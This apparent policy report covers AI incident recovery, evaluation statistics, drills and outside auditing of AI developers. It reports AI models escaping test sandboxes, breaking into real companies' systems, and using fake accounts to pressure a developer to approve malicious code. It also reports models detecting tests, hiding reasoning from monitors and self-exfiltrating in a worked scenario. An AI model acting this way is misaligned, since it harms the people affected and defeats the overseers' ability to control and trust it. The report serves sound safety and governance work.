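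The banks corrected the derivatives weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reports that regulators found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones. But almost three years had passed since the banks submitted the flawed plans, and an AI company may replace its models several times in that time.

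These reviews show that outside scrutiny can improve a plan, but not that the plan would work in a crisis. When Credit Suisse neared collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to a rival, UBS, instead of carrying out its resolution plan. An AI developer's customers may also be harder to move than a bank's, because software built around one model may fail with another, while a deposit is worth the same at another bank.

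### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration told pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure but let the 737 MAX keep flying. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash and a day after European regulators did.

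The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The FAA (2020) identified seven safety issues and matched each with a requirement and a correction. For example, it required that a false reading from one sensor no longer be able to activate MCAS, so Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the system not depend on how quickly the pilots carried out an emergency procedure. Its response to the first crash had relied on pilots reacting well, and this requirement corrected that weakness.

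More than 40 FAA staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review. They made all the findings of compliance themselves instead of delegating any to Boeing. The main approvals, most of them listed in the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), came from several groups:

| Who | What they checked or approved | When |
|---|---|---|
| American, Brazilian, Canadian and European regulators | Pilot training, tried out with airline crews | September 2020 |
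| Advisory board of experts uninvolved in the original approval | Boeing's proposed corrections | Final report on 17 November 2020 |
| FAA | The new design | 17 November 2020 |
| Head of the FAA, after flying the aircraft for two hours | End of the grounding | 18 November 2020 |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Return to service in Europe | January 2021 |

After the order was lifted, airlines still had to update the software, reroute some wires, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers before returning each aircraft to service. Pilots also needed new training.

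The European regulator EASA also looked beyond the direct cause and reviewed the whole flight control system, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). It found that damage to one bundle of wires could also push the nose down, so fixing only MCAS would have left a similar danger in place. EASA prohibited one type of precision flying that Boeing hadn't tested adequately, and gave the company 12 months to assess how well the cockpit alerts worked for pilots.

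Flying magazine reports that victims' families still criticised the FAA's review and the agency's alleged closeness to Boeing. The review was also limited in scope. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, a manufacturing fault unrelated to the flight controls.

### Restoring the 40,000 customers

In the written scenario, the public service goes offline because the test machine could reach its servers. The developer should restore customers' service in order of the harm an outage causes, which may not match how much they pay.

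| Customers | During the outage | Return to the normal service |
|---|---|---|
| 200 whose outage could endanger patients or stop payments | An older model takes over within an hour | First, after each confirms that its own systems work |
| 3,000 with urgent deadlines, such as payroll firms | Their staff do the most urgent work by hand | Next, on the same day |
| 36,800 others | They wait | In groups over two days, so that staff can spot faults |

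Total customer-hours lost is a poor measure of the benefit of restoring critical customers sooner. In the scenario, restoring the 200 critical customers after one hour instead of six saves only 1,000 of the 240,000 customer-hours lost, or about 0.4%, but those hours could include a hospital's busiest shift.

The older model needs its own servers and passwords, and staff have to store its weights where the escaped model can't alter them. The older model also has to work with customers' software. The developer could check this every few months by sending it a sample of each critical customer's usual requests.

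Customers need their own fallback in case the older model fails too. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a fallback plan without staff or money is not a real safeguard. A hospital that plans to return to paper records needs people who still know how to use them, and could test this by working without the model for a morning. The same paper recommends designing software so that customers can switch AI providers.

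### When a stopped model may run again

Reopening the public service and resuming tests of the escaped model are separate decisions. The public service uses different models, so reopening it depends mainly on whether its servers are safe.

| Condition | Public service | Escaped model |
|---|---|---|
| The machines are clean | Staff have rebuilt the servers and replaced their passwords | The same, on a network with no route to the public servers |
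| No copies remain | Searches of the company's servers find none | Two separate searches of outside providers find none for 14 days |
| The safeguards work | A test machine can't reach the public servers | The alarm and the fail-safe each stop a dummy upload while the other is off |
| The model behaves safely | Existing tests still apply | No escapes in 300 varied trials |
| Who signs | Chief executive, with the head of security's written agreement | Head of security and an outside reviewer, either of whom can refuse |

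The six-hour outage in the scenario may have been too short to meet these conditions. The servers' access records were incomplete, so staff couldn't use them to rule out an intrusion and would have had to rebuild the servers.

The number of trials matters because a dangerous model can easily pass a few. In the developer's earlier tests, the model uploaded itself 5% of the time. At that rate, it would have a 36% chance of getting through 20 trials without uploading itself. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 trials in which the model never does so. Even that is weak evidence if the model recognises the test, so the physical limits on the network have to work however the model behaves.

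OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is to judge when restarting is safe. In July 2026, agents reached the internet again the day after tests resumed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that agents escaped a test environment again in September, despite security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic's Fable 5 returned in a more orderly way after the American government's June restrictions. The government had pointed to a way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a filter to block it. Perez notes that access then returned in stages, and that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this process. But blocking a known method is limited evidence that a model is safe. A review like EASA's would also check for other methods with the same effect.

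Gruetzemacher recommends a "safe mode" for diagnosis after a restart, until staff have verified that the threat is gone. The hypothetical developer could run one copy of the model without internet access for a week and stop it again if it looked for passwords.

### Harms that cannot be reversed

No recovery plan can undo a death or the publication of a model's weights. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* advises identifying irreversible actions before an AI system can take them, and controlling those actions more strictly. A developer could do this by marking each irreversible harm in its scenarios, and it should spend its prevention budget on those harms first.

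In the extreme case, people can never regain control of a model. Gruetzemacher concludes that response and recovery plans are useless then, and recommends making this situation less likely, for example by ensuring that power stations keep physical off switches that no software can override. Mengesha wants much more preparation for failure but also holds that prevention remains the better investment against risks to human survival.

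### Whether recovery plans encourage risk-taking

A company that can recover cheaply from accidents may take less care to avoid them. Suppose an accident would cost the developer $100 million and has a 2% chance of happening each year. A safeguard that prevents it for $1.5 million a year is worth buying, because it saves the company $2 million a year on average. If a recovery plan cuts the company's loss to $40 million, the safeguard saves only $800,000 a year. The company then has a financial reason to drop the safeguard, even though an accident may harm everyone else just as much as before.

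Recovery planning can also make people more willing to stop a dangerous model. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know society can cope with it. An engineer may hesitate less if they know that hospitals have a working backup. No study has measured which effect is larger for AI companies.

The effect probably depends on whom the plan protects. Living wills are meant to let a bank fail without a public rescue, so its investors have reason to worry about its risks. A plan that protected only an AI developer's revenue would give the developer less reason to worry about its risks. Making the developer pay for outsiders' losses would restore much of its reason to prevent accidents. If those losses came to $500 million in the example, the safeguard would save the company $10.8 million a year even with the recovery plan in place. Regulators could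 also refuse to count a recovery plan when judging whether a model is safe enough to release.

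## Testing the models, the safeguards and the people

An emergency plan can fail because the model behaves worse than expected, a safeguard lets a determined attacker through, or staff act too late. Developers have to test for each problem separately. The invented developer's model might never try to escape during testing, but the plan could still list the wrong telephone number for the cloud provider. The methods also differ, because testers can run a model hundreds of times in an afternoon but can hold unannounced night drills for engineers only a few times a year.

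### Turning a scenario into a test of the model

Testers measure a model's capabilities (what it can do when it tries) and its tendencies (what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful). To test the capability behind the escape scenario, they would switch off the model's safeguards and tell it to copy itself. To test the tendency, they would give it ordinary work, leave a password in a folder and see what the model does. A developer needs both results because a model that can copy itself but rarely tries to becomes more dangerous the more often people run it.

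For the written scenario, a test of tendencies could take six steps:

1. Choose one event in the chain, such as the model logging in to the cloud account.
2. Build a copy of the setting, with the shared folder, the old file, a fake cloud account and a dummy file in place of the weights.
3. Define failure as something an instrument can record. A login counts, but "deceptive behaviour" is too vague until the testers write down what they mean by it.
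4. Add pressure, for example by setting a task that the model can't finish by permitted means. In July, OpenAI's agents started looking elsewhere for answers when they faced tasks like this.
5. Write down the number of runs, the pass mark, and how to count refusals and broken runs.
6. Run the test, read the records and compare the result with the pass mark.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, though the models could tell tests from real use.

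Mistakes in setting up a test can harm people outside it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during misconfigured tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed some runs, and the fourth incident was discovered later. A wider scan of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

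A run that looks clean may therefore contain a failure that nobody noticed. For this reason, UK AISI treats its counts of models cheating on tests as lower bounds. In one case, the institute had accidentally made a test impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

### How many runs are enough

If a model fails each run independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 runs and a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. The 300 runs without a failure that the recovery plan requires therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs is a quick way to get the same limit.

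The table applies this to the invented developer, on the assumption that staff run the model in 10,000 sessions a year and that a two-hour test run on 16 chips costs $96.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Escape attempts a year at that rate | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 | $2,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | $29,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | $290,000 |
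| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | $2.9 million |

The pass mark should depend on how much harm a failure would do. If the developer can accept at most one escape attempt a year, it needs to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 runs. It could save money by combining two tests. If 300 runs show that the model tries to escape less than 1% of the time, and 300 trials of the network limit show that it fails less than 1% of the time, multiplying the two rates puts the chance of an escape below 1 in 10,000. But this works only if the failures are unrelated, and a model capable enough to plan an escape may also be better at defeating the network limit.

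Testers have to set the pass mark before the first run because a developer could otherwise repeat the test until the model passed. If the developer ran the 300-run test ten times and reported only the best result, a model that fails exactly 1% of the time would have about a 40% chance of passing.

A good model can also fail a strict pass mark. One that fails only once in 1,000 runs still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. The testers could instead allow one failure in 473 runs, which supports the same 1% limit and reduces the good model's chance of rejection to 8%. They would have to choose this rule in advance too.

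All these figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble later use. If testers try 30 situations ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given situation, they have only 30 independent observations. The upper limit is then about 10%, not 1%. If the developer later gives the model a new tool or a faster connection, the old runs may reveal little about what it will do.

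### Testing safeguards against attackers who adapt

Attackers violate the assumption behind these statistics because they don't pick their methods at random. Suppose a filter against dangerous biological questions fails on one wording in 1,000. Someone who tries 1,000 unrelated wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse and share it. One safeguard missed 0.2% to 0.5% of attacks in standard tests but up to 23% of better-prepared ones, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*.

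A better pass mark for a filter is therefore the effort needed to defeat it. The scenario should specify the attacker's skill, time, money and knowledge of the filter, and the testers should have at least as much of each. The developer might hire ten specialists for 40 hours each and pay a bonus to anyone who succeeds. The filter would fail if any of them found a reusable method that got dangerous answers to at least three of ten set questions.

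After repairing a weakness, the developer should bring in new testers, since the first group may only check whether its own method still works. The developer also has to measure how often the filter blocks honest users, because a filter that refused every question about viruses would pass the attack test but be useless to medical researchers.

Passing this test is limited evidence. If all ten specialists fail, up to 26% of equally skilled attackers could still succeed in the same time. A popular service may face thousands of attackers, and some will spend more than 40 hours.

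Mechanical safeguards are easier to test. Staff can send the 2-terabyte dummy file through the network many times and record how much gets out before the connection closes. They should also repeat the test with the other safeguards turned off, because two safeguards tested together may pass even if one never works.

Many developers also use one AI agent to monitor another. The monitor usually reads the other agent's actions and written reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Testers should check whether the monitor still works if the agent disguises what it is doing. In tests where a model had already reasoned about sabotage and then continued with it, UK AISI compared the model's private reasoning with what it told users. The two conflicted in 65% of cases for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and in 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models. A monitor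 that saw only the messages to users could have missed much of this.

### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in a UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model follows its intended goals. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, gives this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning.

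This makes a passed test much weaker evidence. Suppose the invented developer's model is equally suspicious and makes no escape attempt in 300 runs. In about 288 of those runs, it considered that it might be in a test. If suspicion makes it behave better, only the other 12 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and 12 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. Even in those 12, the model may have recognised the test without writing that down.

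The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when it thinks the situation is real. A model may consider the possibility of a test and then act as it would have anyway, as Anthropic asks Claude to do in its published principles. Even a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave well in ordinary work if it suspects a test there too, at least until it learns to distinguish tests from ordinary work.

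Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for cases where recognising a test influenced what the model did. It found such influence in 43% of the records from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave almost no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

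A failed test is still strong evidence. In July 2026, UK AISI asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. In one run, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

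The model's belief that it was in a test did not help the people harmed in these incidents. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in a fully simulated setting to check whether the model would have spared people it thought were real. The model often did reason that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

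Newer models did better in the follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. The cause matters because only better training would make the models safer in ordinary use.

Testers could measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test by giving it the same task in two forms, one that is obviously a test and one built from records of real work. They would need about 760 runs of each form to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3%. The comparison would still underestimate the effect if the model also recognised the realistic form as a test.

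Developers also need to keep monitoring a model after testing it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only during monitored use inside Anthropic, after a new 24-hour review. The institute, an American research group, recommends expanding a model's use in stages and authorising each stage separately. For the invented developer, a passed test could justify the next stage, but not removing the network limit.

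### Tabletop exercises on AI

Planners can test people with tabletop exercises or live drills. A tabletop exercise costs little, takes only a few hours of a minister's time, and can cover events that are too risky to stage. It is a good way to find disputes over who decides. But if a participant says "I would call the cloud provider", nobody learns whether the phone number works. A live drill would show that, and how long the call takes, but it is harder to arrange and could interrupt a real service. A company might therefore use a tabletop exercise to settle who decides, then a live drill to see whether those people can act in time.

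Nearly all the published AI exercises have been tabletops. The first one run by the US federal government took place in June 2024 and lasted four hours, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). More than 50 experts took part, including staff from Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The organisers kept the simulated incident secret, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the exercise was.

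*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise that is closer to the running example. Each run lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 participants, who needed no preparation and played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

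The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. The measures they favoured against China were incompatible with those they favoured against a rogue AI. They wanted a plan for finding infected systems and shutting them down, but said the United States lacked both the plan and the means to carry it out. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far, which makes the developer's response in the first hours more important.

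*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing. In the second half, a rival published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

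The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also could not assess the model independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted agreed triggers, their own technical experts and a review of how exposed essential services were. They found specific advice to the organisations at greatest risk more useful than general warnings.

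RAND's *Infinite Potential* series also includes a scenario in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed by AI. Across ten exercises, 119 participants ranked better disease surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Officials might well face that situation if the invented developer's model escaped.

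Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at several AI companies have also been rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, which may be useful to the companies but would not help an engineer stop an upload.

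These exercises are good evidence of what officials don't know but weak evidence of how a government would perform, because participants often played roles other than their own and did not have to carry out their decisions. The most convincing finding is the lack of agreed triggers and plans, since it came up on both sides of the Atlantic. However, the exercises shared a format, and RAND staff were involved in both series.

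### Why exercises often fail to improve readiness

Hurricane Katrina and COVID-19 both struck within about a year after exercises on similar disasters. Van Loo criticises such exercises because they were voluntary and secret, their scenarios lacked imagination, and nobody properly evaluated how the participating organisations had performed.

People judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can recall an example, and a near miss can make them less careful. NASA engineers repeatedly saw insulating foam break off during shuttle launches, and because no crash followed, they came to see it as less dangerous. In 2003, a piece of foam made a hole in the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and all seven crew members died. Exercises are meant to let people experience failure without anyone dying, which works only if the participants are able to fail.

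The scenario for the New Orleans hurricane exercise closely matched Hurricane Katrina. The contractor imagined 1.1 million people homeless, 20 inches of rain, and 57 chemical plants flooded or shut down. Katrina left about a million people homeless, brought 18 inches of rain, and flooded or shut down more than 50 plants. But FEMA cut the exercise's funding after work had begun and dropped the question of what to do if water broke through the levees, as it did during Katrina. The exercise was voluntary, and many of the key decision-makers did not attend.

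The pandemic exercise Crimson Contagion, by contrast, left out a shortage of tests, a problem its designers could have found by looking abroad. In 2015, South Korea had too few tests during an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS, and people died as a result. It then changed its laws so that new tests could get immediate approval in an emergency. South Korea and the United States recorded their first COVID-19 deaths in the same week. Within seven days, South Korea was testing about 10,000 people a day, more than the United States tested in the whole month after its first death.

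The design of Crimson Contagion also made it hard to learn from mistakes. The organisers fixed the number of infections in advance, so participants could not reduce it by making good decisions. The organisers of this exercise and the hurricane one did not tell participants how many lives better preparation would have saved. The health department kept its draft findings secret until someone leaked them during the pandemic.

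Van Loo proposes a remedy for each weakness:

- Congress would require regular exercises, including for some businesses, such as oil and technology companies. For public health, it would require one at least every two or three years and make the heads of agencies take part.
- An outside body, such as GAO, would oversee the exercises, and agencies would normally publish the results.
- A senior official in each agency would be responsible for imagining unfamiliar disasters and turning them into scenarios.
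- The results would include a frank assessment, perhaps a grade, and estimates of the deaths and economic losses that poor preparation would cause.

The cases support these proposals only in part. South Korea learned from a real outbreak, so its success does not show that a better exercise would have had the same effect. Crimson Contagion revealed the shortage of ventilators, but the shortage remained when COVID-19 arrived. A duty to hold exercises would therefore need to come with a duty to fix the problems they reveal or explain publicly why they were not fixed. Publishing grades could also give agencies a stronger reason to choose easy scenarios, so publication works better if outsiders help choose the scenarios.

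### How often to hold drills

American nuclear regulators have long required power plants to exercise their emergency plans every two years, together with state and local authorities. Plants must vary the scenarios over an eight-year cycle and avoid ones so predictable that staff can respond from memory. The EU's Seveso III Directive, which covers sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, requires operators and authorities at the higher-risk sites to review and test their emergency plans at least every three years, and to revise them where necessary.

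Those intervals would be too long for an AI developer. A chemical plant may keep the same tanks for decades, but Anthropic had four successive Mythos models between April and November 2026. A developer should hold a drill before it begins internal testing of a much more capable model, and after any change that alters the plan's timing, such as a faster connection. A fixed minimum, perhaps two drills a year, would give new staff practice in quieter periods.

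No company can hold enough drills to prove that its staff are reliable. If it holds four and passes them all, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, by the same calculation as for the models. Drills are mainly useful for finding faults, so a developer should focus more on what went wrong than on its pass rate.

### A drill for the escaped model

In the written scenario, the alarm is broken and the engineer doesn't hear of the escape until 04:02, when the first outside copy is already running. The second copy is running by 04:10 and would need about 27 minutes to send its weights to a third provider. Staff have until 04:37, 35 minutes after the engineer hears of the escape, to close the accounts at both providers. The developer can use this 35-minute limit as the pass mark, even if managers think it is too strict.

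The drill takes place at night on a public holiday. A program imitates the model, because using the real one would risk a real escape. The program uploads a file of random data to two rented accounts and stays logged in. The managers of both cloud providers have agreed to the drill, but their night staff don't know about it. The engineer knows there will be a drill sometime in the next three months. A second engineer handles any real alarms, and an observer can stop the drill at any time.

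The results, like the company, are invented:

| Step | Pass mark (minutes after the alert) | First drill | Second drill, with another engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer opens the alert | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| The engineer cancels every login to the first account | 10 | Changed only the password | 9 |
| The first provider closes its account | 20 | 58 | 18 |
| The second provider, abroad, closes its account | 35 | Nobody reached it | 71 |

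In the first drill, the phone number in the plan reached a sales office that did not open until nine. The engineer also changed the password without cancelling existing logins, so the imitation copy kept running. The developer corrected both faults, and the second drill went much better but still failed, because the foreign provider's night staff would not close an account for a caller they could not identify. More practice by the engineer won't solve that, so the developer needs to agree with the provider on how callers will prove their identity.

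A tabletop exercise could have predicted the foreign provider's refusal if someone from the company had taken part. It probably would not have revealed the sales office or the login that still worked after the password change.

### Signs of a staged success

A company that wants to look prepared can design a drill that it is sure to pass. Someone reading the results should look for these signs:

- The staff knew the date, or the company put its most experienced engineer on duty.
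- The team being tested chose the scenario or removed the hardest part, as FEMA did with the levees.
- The organisers set the pass mark after seeing the results, or lowered it.
- The harm in the scenario was the same whatever the participants did.
- An organiser supplied something that staff should have had to find, such as a telephone number.
- The people who would make the decisions in a real emergency sent substitutes.
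- The company discarded failed attempts as invalid, or reported only the last of several.
- The report lists no faults, or doesn't say who will fix them and by when.

Some of these have innocent explanations. A hospital that relies on the model may need to know the date of a drill, and a first exercise may reasonably be easy. A missing list of faults is harder to excuse, since even the hypothetical developer's second drill found a new problem. If there is a list, a reader can check whether the company acted on it, for example by calling the corrected emergency number at night.

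## Outside review: experts, auditors and affected groups

Readers of a company's report on its own drill see only what the company wrote down. An outside reviewer could ask for the discarded attempts, interview the on-duty engineer, and rerun the tests. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, and the EU Code already requires outside evaluators, with exceptions. Several proposals from 2026 go further, but they differ on who should review a developer, who should choose and pay the reviewer, and what should happen after a bad result.

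### What each reviewer can see

Seven kinds of reviewer could check the invented developer's plan for an escaped model, and each could find a different fault.

| Reviewer | What they can usually see | What they might find | Their power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government examiners | Whatever the law lets them demand, including unreleased models | No agency can make the foreign cloud provider act | Orders and penalties, if the law provides them |
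| Licensed private verifiers | Unredacted documents, records and staff | Nobody has tested the alarm since it broke | A report to the regulator |
| Technical evaluators | The model itself | The model finds passwords more often than the company measured | A report on the model's abilities |
| Independent scientists | Published methods and results | The 300 test runs covered only 30 situations | Public criticism |
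| Business customers | Their own use of the model | The backup model fails with a hospital's software | Taking their business elsewhere |
| The developer's workers | Daily practice | The emergency number reaches a sales office | Raising the alarm inside or outside the company |
| The public | Published summaries | The plan compensates customers but not the shops that lost sales | Complaints, lawsuits and votes |

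*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), separates compliance (whether a developer keeps its promises) from adequacy (whether those promises are good enough). ARI would eventually let private verifiers judge compliance, but would always leave adequacy to the government because judgements of adequacy shape the next set of rules.

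### The competing designs and where they stand

The nearest deadline comes from the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies will choose these auditors before the government has settled the minimum standards for their internal controls, which are due a month later.

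The Massachusetts Senate passed a requirement for independent AI evaluations on 24 July as part of a $575 million economic development bill (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The House version has no such requirement. Negotiators from both chambers have had the bill since 30 July, and it lapses unless they agree and both chambers pass it by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026). Anthropic supports the requirement, while OpenAI and Google oppose it (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). OpenAI would prefer yearly audits like those in Illinois.

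Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, Targeted News Service reports. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that Obernolte has not joined the new version, which no longer overrides stronger state laws. It also describes two rival proposals. The SAFE AI Act, now a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model and would rely on private verifiers.

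As first proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules closely resemble that proposal. AB 1405, from the same year, would require auditors to register with the state and let anyone report their misconduct.

| Design | Reviewer | Who chooses the reviewer | When | After a bad finding |
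|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (original form) | State-approved private body | The developer | Before certification | No certificate, so no extra protection in court |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Licensed private verifier | The developer | Continuously | Referral to the Commerce Secretary if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Massachusetts provision | Independent evaluator | The developer | At least every 120 days | The evaluator publishes its disagreement |
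| Anthropic's June framework | At least one independent evaluator | The developer | After the developer's own tests | The government could block or delay release |
| ARI's August framework | Government examiners, later joined by accredited verifiers | The government at first; later the developer picks one verifier and the government another | On a schedule, and after incidents or complaints | Government penalties |
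| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside the company | The government | While developers build their models | Mostly left open |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The government | Before internal use or release | The Commerce Secretary could block release |
| White House accord | Outside auditors | The developer | Hired by 31 December 2026 | None fixed in law |

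Anthropic's framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Quartz reports that fines would depend on worldwide revenue. The proposal for examiners, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is unsigned and dates from November. Like the Anthropic and ARI frameworks, it is a nonbinding proposal to legislators.

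### Access, timing and consequences

Most of these designs formally give reviewers broad access. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment offered the day before the vote, gives evaluators access to the unredacted documents and the developer's most capable models. It also requires the developer to give reasonable answers to their questions. But the developer may make them work on its premises and restrict their note-taking, which could leave an evaluator unable to recheck a calculation the next day. It would be better to let reviewers take notes and store the notes in a locked room that the regulator can enter.

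The unsigned November framework would give examiners full access to facilities and models, but only for national security purposes. They could study the escaped model in detail, but they could not review the 5,500 lost programming jobs in the earlier example, and probably not the hospital's backup.

Timing the evaluations is harder. Anthropic's four Mythos models in 2026 came about ten weeks apart. Under the Massachusetts provision, 17 weeks could pass between evaluations, so a model could be out of date before an evaluator looked at it. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this by having evaluators test each model before the company uses it, even internally. However, Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

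The proposals differ in what happens after a bad finding. Under the Massachusetts amendment, evaluators would have to report whether they disagreed with any claim in the company's risk report, including its overall estimate of the danger, but the company wouldn't have to reply or delay a model. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, this kind of verification would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which is perhaps five companies. Companies with at least $1 billion in spending and more than $50 million in revenue would need only a yearly compliance audit.

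The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a verifier to judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate, meaning that they make its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is only partly technical. A testing firm may be good at estimating how often a model escapes, but it has no special authority to decide how many deaths a medical breakthrough would justify. The standard could also let a very useful model pass with weaker safeguards than a less useful one.

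The bill also gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Verifiers might protect themselves by listing every weakness they could imagine. The regulator could discourage this by making them rank their findings and say which ones should stop a release.

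### When the reviewed company pays

Reviewers who depend on a company for their fees may hesitate to criticise it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants there. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had others remeasure a sample of those plants. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accurate reports.

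Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

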